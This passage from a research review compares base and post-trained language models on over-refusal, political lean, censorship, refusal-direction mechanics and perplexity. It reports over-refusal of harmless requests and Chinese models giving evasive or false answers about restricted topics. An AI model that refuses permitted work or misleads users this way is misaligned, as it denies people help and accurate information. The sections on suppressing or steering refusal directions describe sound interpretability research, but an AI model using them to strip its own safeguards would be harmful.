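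Rates from different papers are also hard to combine. *FalseReject* found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.5% of OR-Bench prompts, while *aiXamine* (2025) scored the model 73.7 out of 100, which implies it refused about a quarter. The two papers may have used different parts of the benchmark. The same model refused 48% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject's own, harder test, so even a recent instruct model can look overcautious on one test and not on another.

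### Political questionnaires

A political question has no single correct answer, so researchers measure which side a model takes. Early work included opinion surveys by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023 and political orientation tests by Rozado in 2024. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this literature, most of it centred on the United States, found that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) similarly found base models near zero on its scale and instruct models to the left, though none was extreme. The size of the lean varied with the questionnaire.

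*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares models with real voters more carefully. The researchers gave policy questions from two large US election surveys to the base and instruct versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version had to support or oppose each policy ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers then placed its most common answers on a scale fitted to the voters' answers. In 2022, strong Democrats averaged −3.1 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2.

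The Falcon and Qwen base models scored near the centre, and the Llama base model scored −1.7. All three instruct versions scored about −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. The shift was 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. Results on the 2024 questions were similar. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan lean. That is fair for these three families, although Llama's base model already had some of that lean.

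The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which doesn't make them moderates. They were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the instruct versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Reversing the options left more than 85% of the base models' usual answers unchanged, so they weren't answering at random.

Other base models fail that check completely. The Mistral Nemo base model always picked whichever option came first, so the researchers excluded it. If they had tested only one order of the options, it would have appeared to support every policy. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, and its instruct version did so in 1,156. Answering "no" this consistently would be scored as an ideology on a questionnaire, and which ideology would depend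 on how many of the statements were left-wing.

Recording only "yes" or "no" hides how strongly a model favors its answer. In the same study, the Llama 70B base model answered "yes" in 70% of cases, but the probability it gave to "yes" averaged 55%, with a spread of only 9 points across questions. After instruction tuning, the average was 50% and the spread was 41 points. The base model was close to evenly split between the two answers on most questions, while the instruct model usually favored one strongly.

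A model's answer is good evidence of a stable view only if it stays consistent when the options are reordered or the statement is paraphrased or reversed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffles the options so that a model that chooses by their order ends up near the centre of the political map. It still finds that the larger instruction-tuned models mostly lean left and libertarian, but warns that this doesn't prove every model has a stable ideology.

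Deployed chat models give fairly consistent political answers when the instruction is reworded. Aldahoul and colleagues varied the instruction to 33 such models in several ways and found agreement with the original answers of about 0.7 (Cohen's kappa). Asking models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter was the most disruptive change and led several to refuse. This suggests that the measured positions depend partly on the role in the prompt.

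### Topics restricted in China

Chinese regulations require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity. A refusal on these topics may be unrelated to preventing harm.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Asking in English lowered refusal rates, but by much less than the gap between the Chinese and American models. That gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. These results suggest deliberate restriction more than a general effect of Chinese training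 text, but the study is observational and can't establish the cause.

Counting refusals misses evasive and false answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, where the model refuses, from "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers to Pan and Xu's questions were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Ignorance can't fully explain such errors, because *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often answer such questions falsely but occasionally get them right. A judge for political questions therefore needs a separate label for false answers, which the four classes for harmful requests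 don't include.

Political refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those based on factual claims critical of China. The drop was under 10 points for ten of the nineteen models tested.

The evidence on when models acquire these restrictions is mostly indirect, because studies of models' answers rarely include base models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared internal activations. The activations of the Qwen2.5 base and instruct versions diverged on prompts about topics sensitive in China, while those of a Llama 2 pair did not. We would expect this if post-training introduced the restrictions, but different activations don't necessarily mean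 different answers.

DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 come from the same base model. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to V3, which censored only about 13%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the prompts were selected for R1's failure to answer them properly. Even so, differences in post-training must account for much of the gap.

Pretraining text may also matter, and not only for Chinese developers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model, on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China (PRC). The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the statement was in the Simplified characters standard in mainland China, 0.06 when it was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 when it was in English.

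Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's legislature, used pairs of opposing statements to prevent a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" from looking like an opinion. The score for each pair is

$$d = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Taiwan's position})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{the PRC's position}),$$

and the overall score is the average across pairs. A model that always answers "no", like the OLMo base model, scores 0. Bolt scored +0.58 in Traditional characters, +0.57 in English and +0.05 in Simplified characters. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no gap between scripts.

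One possible reason is that each script leads the model to predict the kind of text usually written in that script. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Simplified passages about Taiwan used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional passages did. But NVIDIA also used output from Chinese developers' models in post-training, and Ko didn't test a base version, so the cause remains uncertain.

The Qwen model in the same study affirmed in both scripts that Taiwan is part of the PRC, even when the statement used the name "Republic of China (Taiwan)". Its answer looks much more like a stable position than Bolt's, which depended on the script of the question.

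## Whether refusal is learned before or after pretraining ends

Some base models refuse about half of the harmful requests in a test set, and their chat-aligned versions refuse most of them. Post-training could strengthen a tendency that pretraining left in the model, or build a new mechanism that takes over. Refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same output. Researchers have therefore compared the internals of the two versions, and a few have changed the pretraining data to see how that affects the model later.

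The evidence suggests that refusal is learned partly during pretraining and partly afterward. Base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and can write refusals. Post-training makes the model reliably refuse when it recognizes a harmful request, and it changes the internal signal so much that the base model's version may no longer work.

### Finding a refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. To find a refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

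$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x^{(l)}(t)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}x^{(l)}(t).$$

Here $x^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for a token near the end of prompt $t$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used 128 prompts in each set. The researchers calculated a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts.

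The usual way to compare two directions $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero, so a value of 0.2 is low but very unlikely to be a coincidence.

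Similarity alone doesn't show that a direction does anything. Steering tests that by adding the direction to the activations while the model is running:

$$x^{(l)}\leftarrow x^{(l)}+c\,r^{(l)},$$

where $c$ sets the strength. With $c=1$, this made 13 chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing the direction had the opposite effect, so it plays a causal part in refusal.

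However, the formula captures any average difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic and writing style, and the sets usually come from different datasets. The researchers acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### The case for inheritance

The same researchers checked whether the chat model's direction was already active in the base model. They ran four base models and their chat versions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the direction from the chat model. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training and that safety training puts it to use.

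That conclusion is reasonable if "the representation" means recognising a harmful request. A model trained on a large amount of text would need to distinguish pages about bombs from pages about yoga, even if it never refused anything. The result doesn't show that the base model uses this representation to refuse.

The 2024 comparison of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 1 found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average. The researchers also used 32 pairs of prompts to extract directions from both the base and chat versions. Adding these directions to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%. It also made them refuse harmless requests, which is better evidence that the directions cause refusal, because base models would be unlikely to refuse those otherwise.

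A direction taken from a chat model can trigger refusals in a base model, which has had no post-training, so the base model must already have some way of turning it into a refusal. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers concluded that post-training mostly strengthens an existing mechanism.

Llama 1 fitted this account less well. Steering still induced refusals, but the base model's direction often produced incompetent ones, and the directions transferred less well between Llama 1 and Vicuna. Chatbot text in the newer models' pretraining data could explain the difference, but so could Llama 1's weaker abilities.

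### The case for change

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer, from the base model to its post-trained versions. They used the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's Instruct version, and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which the Allen Institute made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models.

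They then added directions to each model and gave it 100 harmless prompts. The table shows how many responses began with a refusal phrase.

| Model | No steering | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | – |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, although it made the base model refuse 59 of the 100 harmless prompts. The Instruct model evidently responds to something else.

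Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the old direction is of limited use afterwards. This fits the Instruct model well, but the 85% result for the Tulu model is a strong effect, so the base direction transferred to that model fairly successfully on this test. The two post-trained models were also more alike than their separate origins might suggest, since the direction from the Tulu model made Meta's Instruct model refuse 98% of the harmless prompts.

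The difference between 85% and 8% could mean that the signal drifts further from the original as post-training continues, since the Tulu checkpoint had been through only one stage. It could also be because Meta and the Allen Institute used different data. Repeating the test on the later stages of Tulu 3 would help separate these explanations.

A second set of experiments in the paper makes it harder to dismiss the refusal direction's low similarity between models as a flaw in the method, because the same method found another direction that did persist through post-training. Du and colleagues used the same subtraction on true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", to find a "truthfulness direction", which was very similar in all three models. On statements about cities, a classifier built from the base model's direction was correct about 96% of the time on the Instruct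 model's activations, slightly better than one built from the Instruct model's own direction.

### How both results can hold

The studies differ in which model supplies the direction and which receives it. Directions from chat models work in base models, but directions from base models often fail in chat models. The choice of models doesn't explain the different results, because Du and colleagues report the same limited transfer for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the pairs in which steering the base model had succeeded.

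A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose that, inside the base model, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in their harmfulness, $h$, and in their writing style, $s$. Inside the chat model, they differ in harmfulness and in a signal to begin a refusal, $f$. If $h$, $s$ and $f$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the two refusal directions might be

$$r_{\text{base}}=h+2s,\qquad r_{\text{chat}}=h+2f,\qquad \cos(r_{\text{base}},r_{\text{chat}})=\frac{1}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5}=0.2.$$

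Du and colleagues found that the base and chat directions are mostly different. A harmful prompt still moves the base model's activations along the chat direction, because both directions contain the harmfulness component $h$. Adding the chat direction to the base model supplies $f$, which may make the model refuse if it can already write refusals. The base direction contains harmfulness and style but no $f$, so adding it to the chat model may not be enough to cause a refusal.

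Real activations are messier than this example. The paper on the single direction describes the chat direction as similarly active in base and chat models, a closer match than the example would produce. Independent research still supports the basic idea. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and other work that separates recognising a harmful request from acting on that recognition.

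The choice of layer could exaggerate the contrast. Du and colleagues added each direction at the layer it came from, but the best layer in the base model may be one where such a signal has little effect on the Instruct model. In a version of Qwen3 8B with supervised fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering towards refusal cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 28.2 points at the layers where the direction was largest, but by only 10.8 points at the layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal.

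Steering can also damage the model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy barely changed. A high refusal rate under steering is therefore more convincing if the researchers also show that the model can still do other tasks.

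### The training method changes the direction

Post-training doesn't lead every model to the same refusal direction. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues examined the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from their over-refusal comparison, which they had trained by supervised fine-tuning, with or without reasoning, or by ORPO. They used 256 pairs of prompts to extract a refusal direction from each version, then compared the directions layer by layer.

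In all three families, each method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The ordinary supervised and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than to the reasoning version's. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the ordinary supervised and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

In the reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually through the network, while in the other two versions it peaked in the middle or later layers and then shrank. This makes some sense, because when a model is trained to write out its reasoning first, its first word doesn't have to depend on whether it will refuse.

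These results support the case that the direction changes, but they don't show that the inherited part disappears. A new direction can be far from the old one and still contain it, as in the toy example. The labels were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

A single direction may also be too simple a description of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues note that more recent studies represent it as a cone containing several independent directions. If so, two versions of a model could share much of the cone even if their average directions look quite different.

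### The first few words

The outputs of base and aligned models also suggest that post-training changes less than the refusal rates imply. In 2024, Qi and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same harmful requests and the same partial answers, and found that their next-token predictions differed most in the first few tokens of the answer and much less later on.

Because a model writes one token at a time, changing the first few words of its response can be enough to make it refuse. Almost any language model, even one with no safety training, will continue "I'm sorry, but I can't" with a refusal. On this view, post-training mainly teaches the model to begin with those words, and the model already learned how to continue them during pretraining.

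This is good evidence that much of the visible change is shallow, but weaker evidence about where refusal comes from. The opening words usually determine whether a response refuses or complies, so any method of teaching refusal would have a large effect on them. An entirely new mechanism could produce the same pattern.

Later studies looked for a similar concentration inside the network. Nguyen and colleagues report that one study traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons.

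In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues reported a change that affects more than the opening words of a response, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They studied how models produce harmful answers, not how they refuse. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the most important of the rest to zero.

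Zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The models kept most other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests for financial advice. Zeroing weights chosen using only malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to rely on some of the same weights. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

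The evidence for a link to post-training comes from repeating this experiment on different versions of the same model. In aligned models, Orgad and colleagues could remove much of the harmful output with little loss of accuracy on trivia questions. In base models, harmful output and trivia accuracy tended to fall together. The Qwen base models, which already refused some requests, were a partial exception.

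In Olmo 3 7B, the researchers could impair harmful answers independently of refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. In the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separation between the two came from refusal itself. This is surprising because supervised fine-tuning had already produced nearly all of Olmo's improvement in safety, which suggests that the stage that most changes the model's behaviour may not be the one that most reorganises its weights.

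Orgad and colleagues attribute the separation to alignment training. That is plausible, especially because they found no separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has little safety training, once refusal no longer interfered. But each later checkpoint has also had more training of every kind, and they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could rule this out as the cause.

### Adding safety data to pretraining

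All the evidence so far comes from models that developers had already trained. A more direct approach is to change the pretraining data, keep the post-training the same, and compare the results.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, included refusals in the pretraining data for models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. It turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, and then into educational articles about why such behaviour is wrong. Some speakers were called "User" and "Assistant", and others had personal names or roles such as teacher and student, so the refusals came from many kinds of people.

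The researchers tested the models before any post-training, using harmful requests reworded as text to complete. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, while the one pretrained with safety data did so 11% of the time. This shows that pretraining data can greatly affect a base model's safety, although the test didn't measure refusal.

All the models looked similarly safe after identical instruction tuning that included refusals, but the differences returned when the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a harmless set of maths problems. The table shows how often models with different pretraining data gave harmful answers after this fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds to the one before it.

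| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages plus rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| Plus educational articles | 20.0% |

Adding a special warning marker to unsafe text during pretraining, so that software can steer the model away from such text as it writes, lowered the rate to about 8%. Introducing the marker only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%. The effect therefore lasted much better when the model learned the marker in pretraining.

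The most relevant ingredient is the refusal conversations, which lowered the rate by 8.5 points even though instruction tuning later trained every model on refusals. That figure isn't a general estimate of how much refusals in pretraining help, because the benefit of each ingredient may depend on the order in which the researchers added them.

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly worse (second row of the table). Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Simply removing unsafe pages doesn't seem to teach refusal, so developers' filtering of unsafe text may not explain why base models refuse. A filter that removed only helpful answers to harmful requests might work differently.

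*Beyond Safe Data* gives another reason why filtering may fail. The researchers trained small models from scratch on data about invented drugs and their effects. They treated asking what a drug does as acceptable and asking which drug would cause a particular injury as unacceptable, and removed every training example of the second kind. The models could still work out the forbidden answers by reversing facts such as "drug B leads to heart failure".

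After post-training, all the models refused direct harmful requests. But the filtered model still gave forbidden answers in 30.6% of cases when testers supplied the start of the response, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

The paper proposes inserting a short safety verdict after every passage of the pretraining text, so that the model learns to judge text as it writes. This reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with accuracy at 75%. The artificial world is much tidier than the real one, but the experiment shows that a model can acquire a harmful ability from harmless text, whereas refusal had to be taught.

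### When the safety data arrives

If early training has the most lasting effect, safety data should work best when introduced from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models of the same size on the same kinds of data, for 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The models saw only safe text until the safety data was introduced.

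With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those whose safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, after 120 or 360 billion tokens. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result. After instruction tuning, starting in the middle was again safest. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% worked best.

Starting early also gave the best results when the software used the warning marker to steer the model's writing, and it made safe and unsafe text easier to distinguish using the model's activations. So a model that separates safe from harmful text more clearly in its activations does not necessarily behave more safely. This is a good reason not to treat an active "refusal direction" in a base model as proof that the model will refuse.

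Models that started seeing safety data earlier also saw more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. They offer only hypotheses about why, such as that a model learns safety better once it has learned the basics of language.

### The last 500 million tokens

The best-controlled experiment, in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, concerns the very end of pretraining. It starts with a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had seen about 49 billion tokens. The researchers made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, filtered web text, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft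 answers and critiques of those drafts, not just refusals.

The researchers then gave all six models the same supervised fine-tuning, on 100,000 examples that included refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. They repeated this post-training with three random seeds. After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text models scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability, so an ordinary evaluation would not have distinguished them.

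DPO then lowered both models' refusal rates, but by different amounts. The table shows each model's drop in percentage points on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The model with safety text kept about a quarter of the refusals that the other model lost. The remaining four sources gave little or no protection. The results were similar when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, and when they used Pythia 1B instead of OLMo. Putting the safety text earlier in pretraining, instead of at the end, did not give the same protection.

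In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning clearly taught the refusals, but pretraining affected how long they lasted. Asking only whether refusal is learned before or after pretraining ends misses this effect. Two models can learn to refuse at the same stage, from the same examples and to the same degree, and still differ in how long their refusals last because their pretraining data differed.

The effect may be smaller in commercial models. The safety text made up about 1% of the training up to that point, and the protection fell almost to zero when the window was a much smaller share. But developers use final phases far longer than this window. In Olmo 3's pretraining, the late phase that included instruction data was 200 times as long.

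### What would settle the question

None of these experiments removes refusals from the pretraining data. They add safety data, change when it is introduced or filter out unsafe pages, but they leave in the ordinary human refusals that may have taught Llama 1 to decline requests. The missing experiment would train models from scratch on three versions of the same public dataset. The first would be unchanged, the second would have as many human and chatbot refusals as possible replaced with other conversations of similar length, and the third would have extra refusals added.

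All of them would then get the same post-training, except that the number of refusal examples would vary in small steps from zero to several thousand. If post-training creates refusal from scratch, the models should need about the same number of examples to reach, say, a 90% refusal rate. If it strengthens a tendency learned in pretraining, the model that saw no refusals in pretraining should need many more examples, and later training should undo its refusals more easily.

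The researchers would also need to extract a refusal direction at every checkpoint, using the same prompts and format, and test whether it transfers from base to chat and from chat to base. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. A phrase list wouldn't be enough to score the responses, because steering can damage a model as well as make it refuse.

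Such an experiment is practical at the 1 to 2 billion parameters used in the pretraining studies. Its answer is less certain to hold for much larger models. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers became easier to separate from other abilities as models grew, so the balance between what a model learns in pretraining and what post-training adds may change with size.

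## Perplexity in each version, before and after fine-tuning

Besides affecting refusals, post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting text that isn't chat, such as encyclopedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is also the usual way to check how well a model has adapted to a small specialised corpus. It takes little compute and needs no judge to grade answers, because the model doesn't generate any. But the result depends heavily on the text, the format and the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and is easy to overinterpret.

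### From token probabilities to perplexity

Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss that pretraining lowers, the average negative log-probability per token.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

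One badly predicted token can outweigh several good predictions. If the model gave a fourth token in the text a probability of 0.001, perplexity would rise from 4 to about 16. Overconfident mistakes therefore raise a model's perplexity sharply.

### One name for three measurements

Papers use "perplexity" for at least three measurements. One is perplexity on a fixed reference text, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103, which measures how well a model predicts general prose. If it rises after fine-tuning, the model has lost some of that ability. This perplexity doesn't measure whether the model follows instructions or declines harmful ones.

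A perplexity value also means little unless we know which text it was measured on. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), one fine-tuned instruct model with 3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 1.7 on school maths problems, 2.9 on code and 9.1 on Wikipedia text.

Perplexity on held-out text from the fine-tuning corpus shows whether the model has learned the corpus's vocabulary and style well enough to predict new examples, but not whether it has learned the facts. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters whose perplexity on medical text halved within 10,000 training steps. Its accuracy on a four-option medical exam reached only 27.9%, when guessing would give 25%. A larger model might have learned more facts from the same text.

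Researchers also use a separate model to score the tested model's output. The resulting perplexity measures how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to its quality, and does not measure harm. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

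Such scores can still settle narrow questions. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) examines why instruct models give much poorer answers under simple constraints, such as a ban on commas. When base models scored thorough answers without commas, the perplexity was only 1.15 times that of ordinary answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, so the main reason was not that such text is very unusual.

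The same model should score the outputs of both versions, because chat models assign very high probability to their own writing. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the average probability that models gave to their most likely next token. It was nearly 0.9 when a model trained with RLHF continued its own text, and well below 0.7 for base models.

### Tokenizers and templates

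Perplexity per token isn't comparable between models that split text differently. Suppose two models both give the word "locksmith" a probability of 0.01. If the first treats it as one token, its perplexity on the word is 100, but if the second splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 each, its perplexity is 10.

The solution is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of words or bytes. For a text of $B$ bytes,

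$$\text{bits per byte}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) reports bits per byte, perplexity per byte and perplexity per word. Perplexity per token is suitable for comparing the base and chat versions of one model, since they normally share a tokenizer, but not for comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model, since their tokenizers differ.

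Chat templates cause a different problem, because a model predicts text better in a format it has seen in training. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports perplexities for diffusion language models, which fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Two models fine-tuned with one template had perplexities of about 5 on prompts in that template and about 12 on prompts in another. The public version of the model had perplexities of 11.5 and 9.2, so the template determined which model had the lower perplexity. The effect may be smaller or larger in ordinary language models, but scoring the base version on plain text and the chat version inside its template would mix the difference between the versions with the difference in format.

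Using plain text for both versions is the sensible default for a corpus of documents, but the missing chat template may account for part of the chat version's higher perplexity.

*Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting the perplexity calculation at the second token, because the first can have a very low probability, which affects short texts more than long ones. If the researcher cuts documents into chunks, both versions of the model need chunks of the same length, since tokens near the start of a chunk have less context.

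### Llama 2 before and after a small fine-tuning run

In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) report perplexity on WikiText-103 for both versions of Llama-2-7B, measured before and after fine-tuning to check for side effects. They fine-tuned the models to stop the order of the options from affecting answers to multiple-choice questions. They used LoRA to train both versions on about 12,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, either in the standard format or in one that hides the order of the options.

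| Version | Before | After, order hidden | After, standard format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.66 | 12.76 | 12.81 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 17.04 | 15.36 | 15.85 |

Before this fine-tuning run, the chat version's perplexity was 35% higher than the base model's. The base model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 7.9%, compared with 5.9% for the chat version.

Fine-tuning raised the base model's perplexity by about 1% and lowered the chat version's by 7% to 10%, which closed between a quarter and two fifths of the gap between the two. Brown and McIlroy suggest that fine-tuning may have undone some of the instruction tuning. This is plausible because Meta's post-training had moved the chat version away from predicting documents and towards writing replies, and further training on quiz questions could have moved it partly back. The base model had no post-training to undo,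 which would explain why its perplexity didn't fall.

Another possible explanation is that the chat version was overconfident and the fine-tuning run merely made it less confident, which would lower its perplexity without restoring any lost ability. Brown and McIlroy tested accuracy and perplexity but not refusals, so their results don't show whether the run weakened the model's safety training.

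Overconfidence is unlikely to explain all of the original gap between the versions. Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 on predicting the last word of narrative passages, and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. This count depends on the order of the model's guesses, not on its confidence. It averaged 7.6 for the 7B base model and 10.0 for the 7B chat model, and 6.2 and 8.6 for the 70B versions. Post-training had made the models' guesses worse as well as changing their confidence.

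### Text that the chat version predicts better

Average perplexity can hide a lot of variation. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

| Model | Perplexity per word | Difference from the 7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.86 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.91 | +4.06 |
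| Llama-2-13B | 8.77 | −1.08 |
| OLMo-7B | 9.80 | – |
| OLMo-7B-DPO | 12.76 | +2.96 |
| OLMo-13B | 8.76 | −1.05 |

By this measure, post-training cost roughly three to four times as much as the extra 6 billion parameters gained.

Tjuatja and Neubig then looked for kinds of text on which two models differed. For every word, they combined a numerical representation of its context with the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such data into simpler features, grouped similar words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded labels that didn't fit.

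The researchers found 26 groups that clearly separated Llama-2-7B from its chat version, and the chat version did better on 17 of them. It was better at several features of narrative style, web markup and some common grammatical constructions. The base model was better at source credits and archival formatting. In the OLMo pair, the post-trained version was better at completing set phrases, such as those beginning "so much the".

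These results are compatible with the chat version's much higher perplexity because a count of groups doesn't reflect how many words each one covers or how large the errors are. A model can predict many kinds of phrase better and still have a worse average if it is badly wrong about the rest.

The gap between versions may therefore be smaller on a niche corpus full of dialogue than on one of old catalogue records. But dialogue alone doesn't seem to reverse the gap, since Li and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF had higher perplexity than their base models even on chat transcripts and instruction data.

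### Perplexity and domain knowledge

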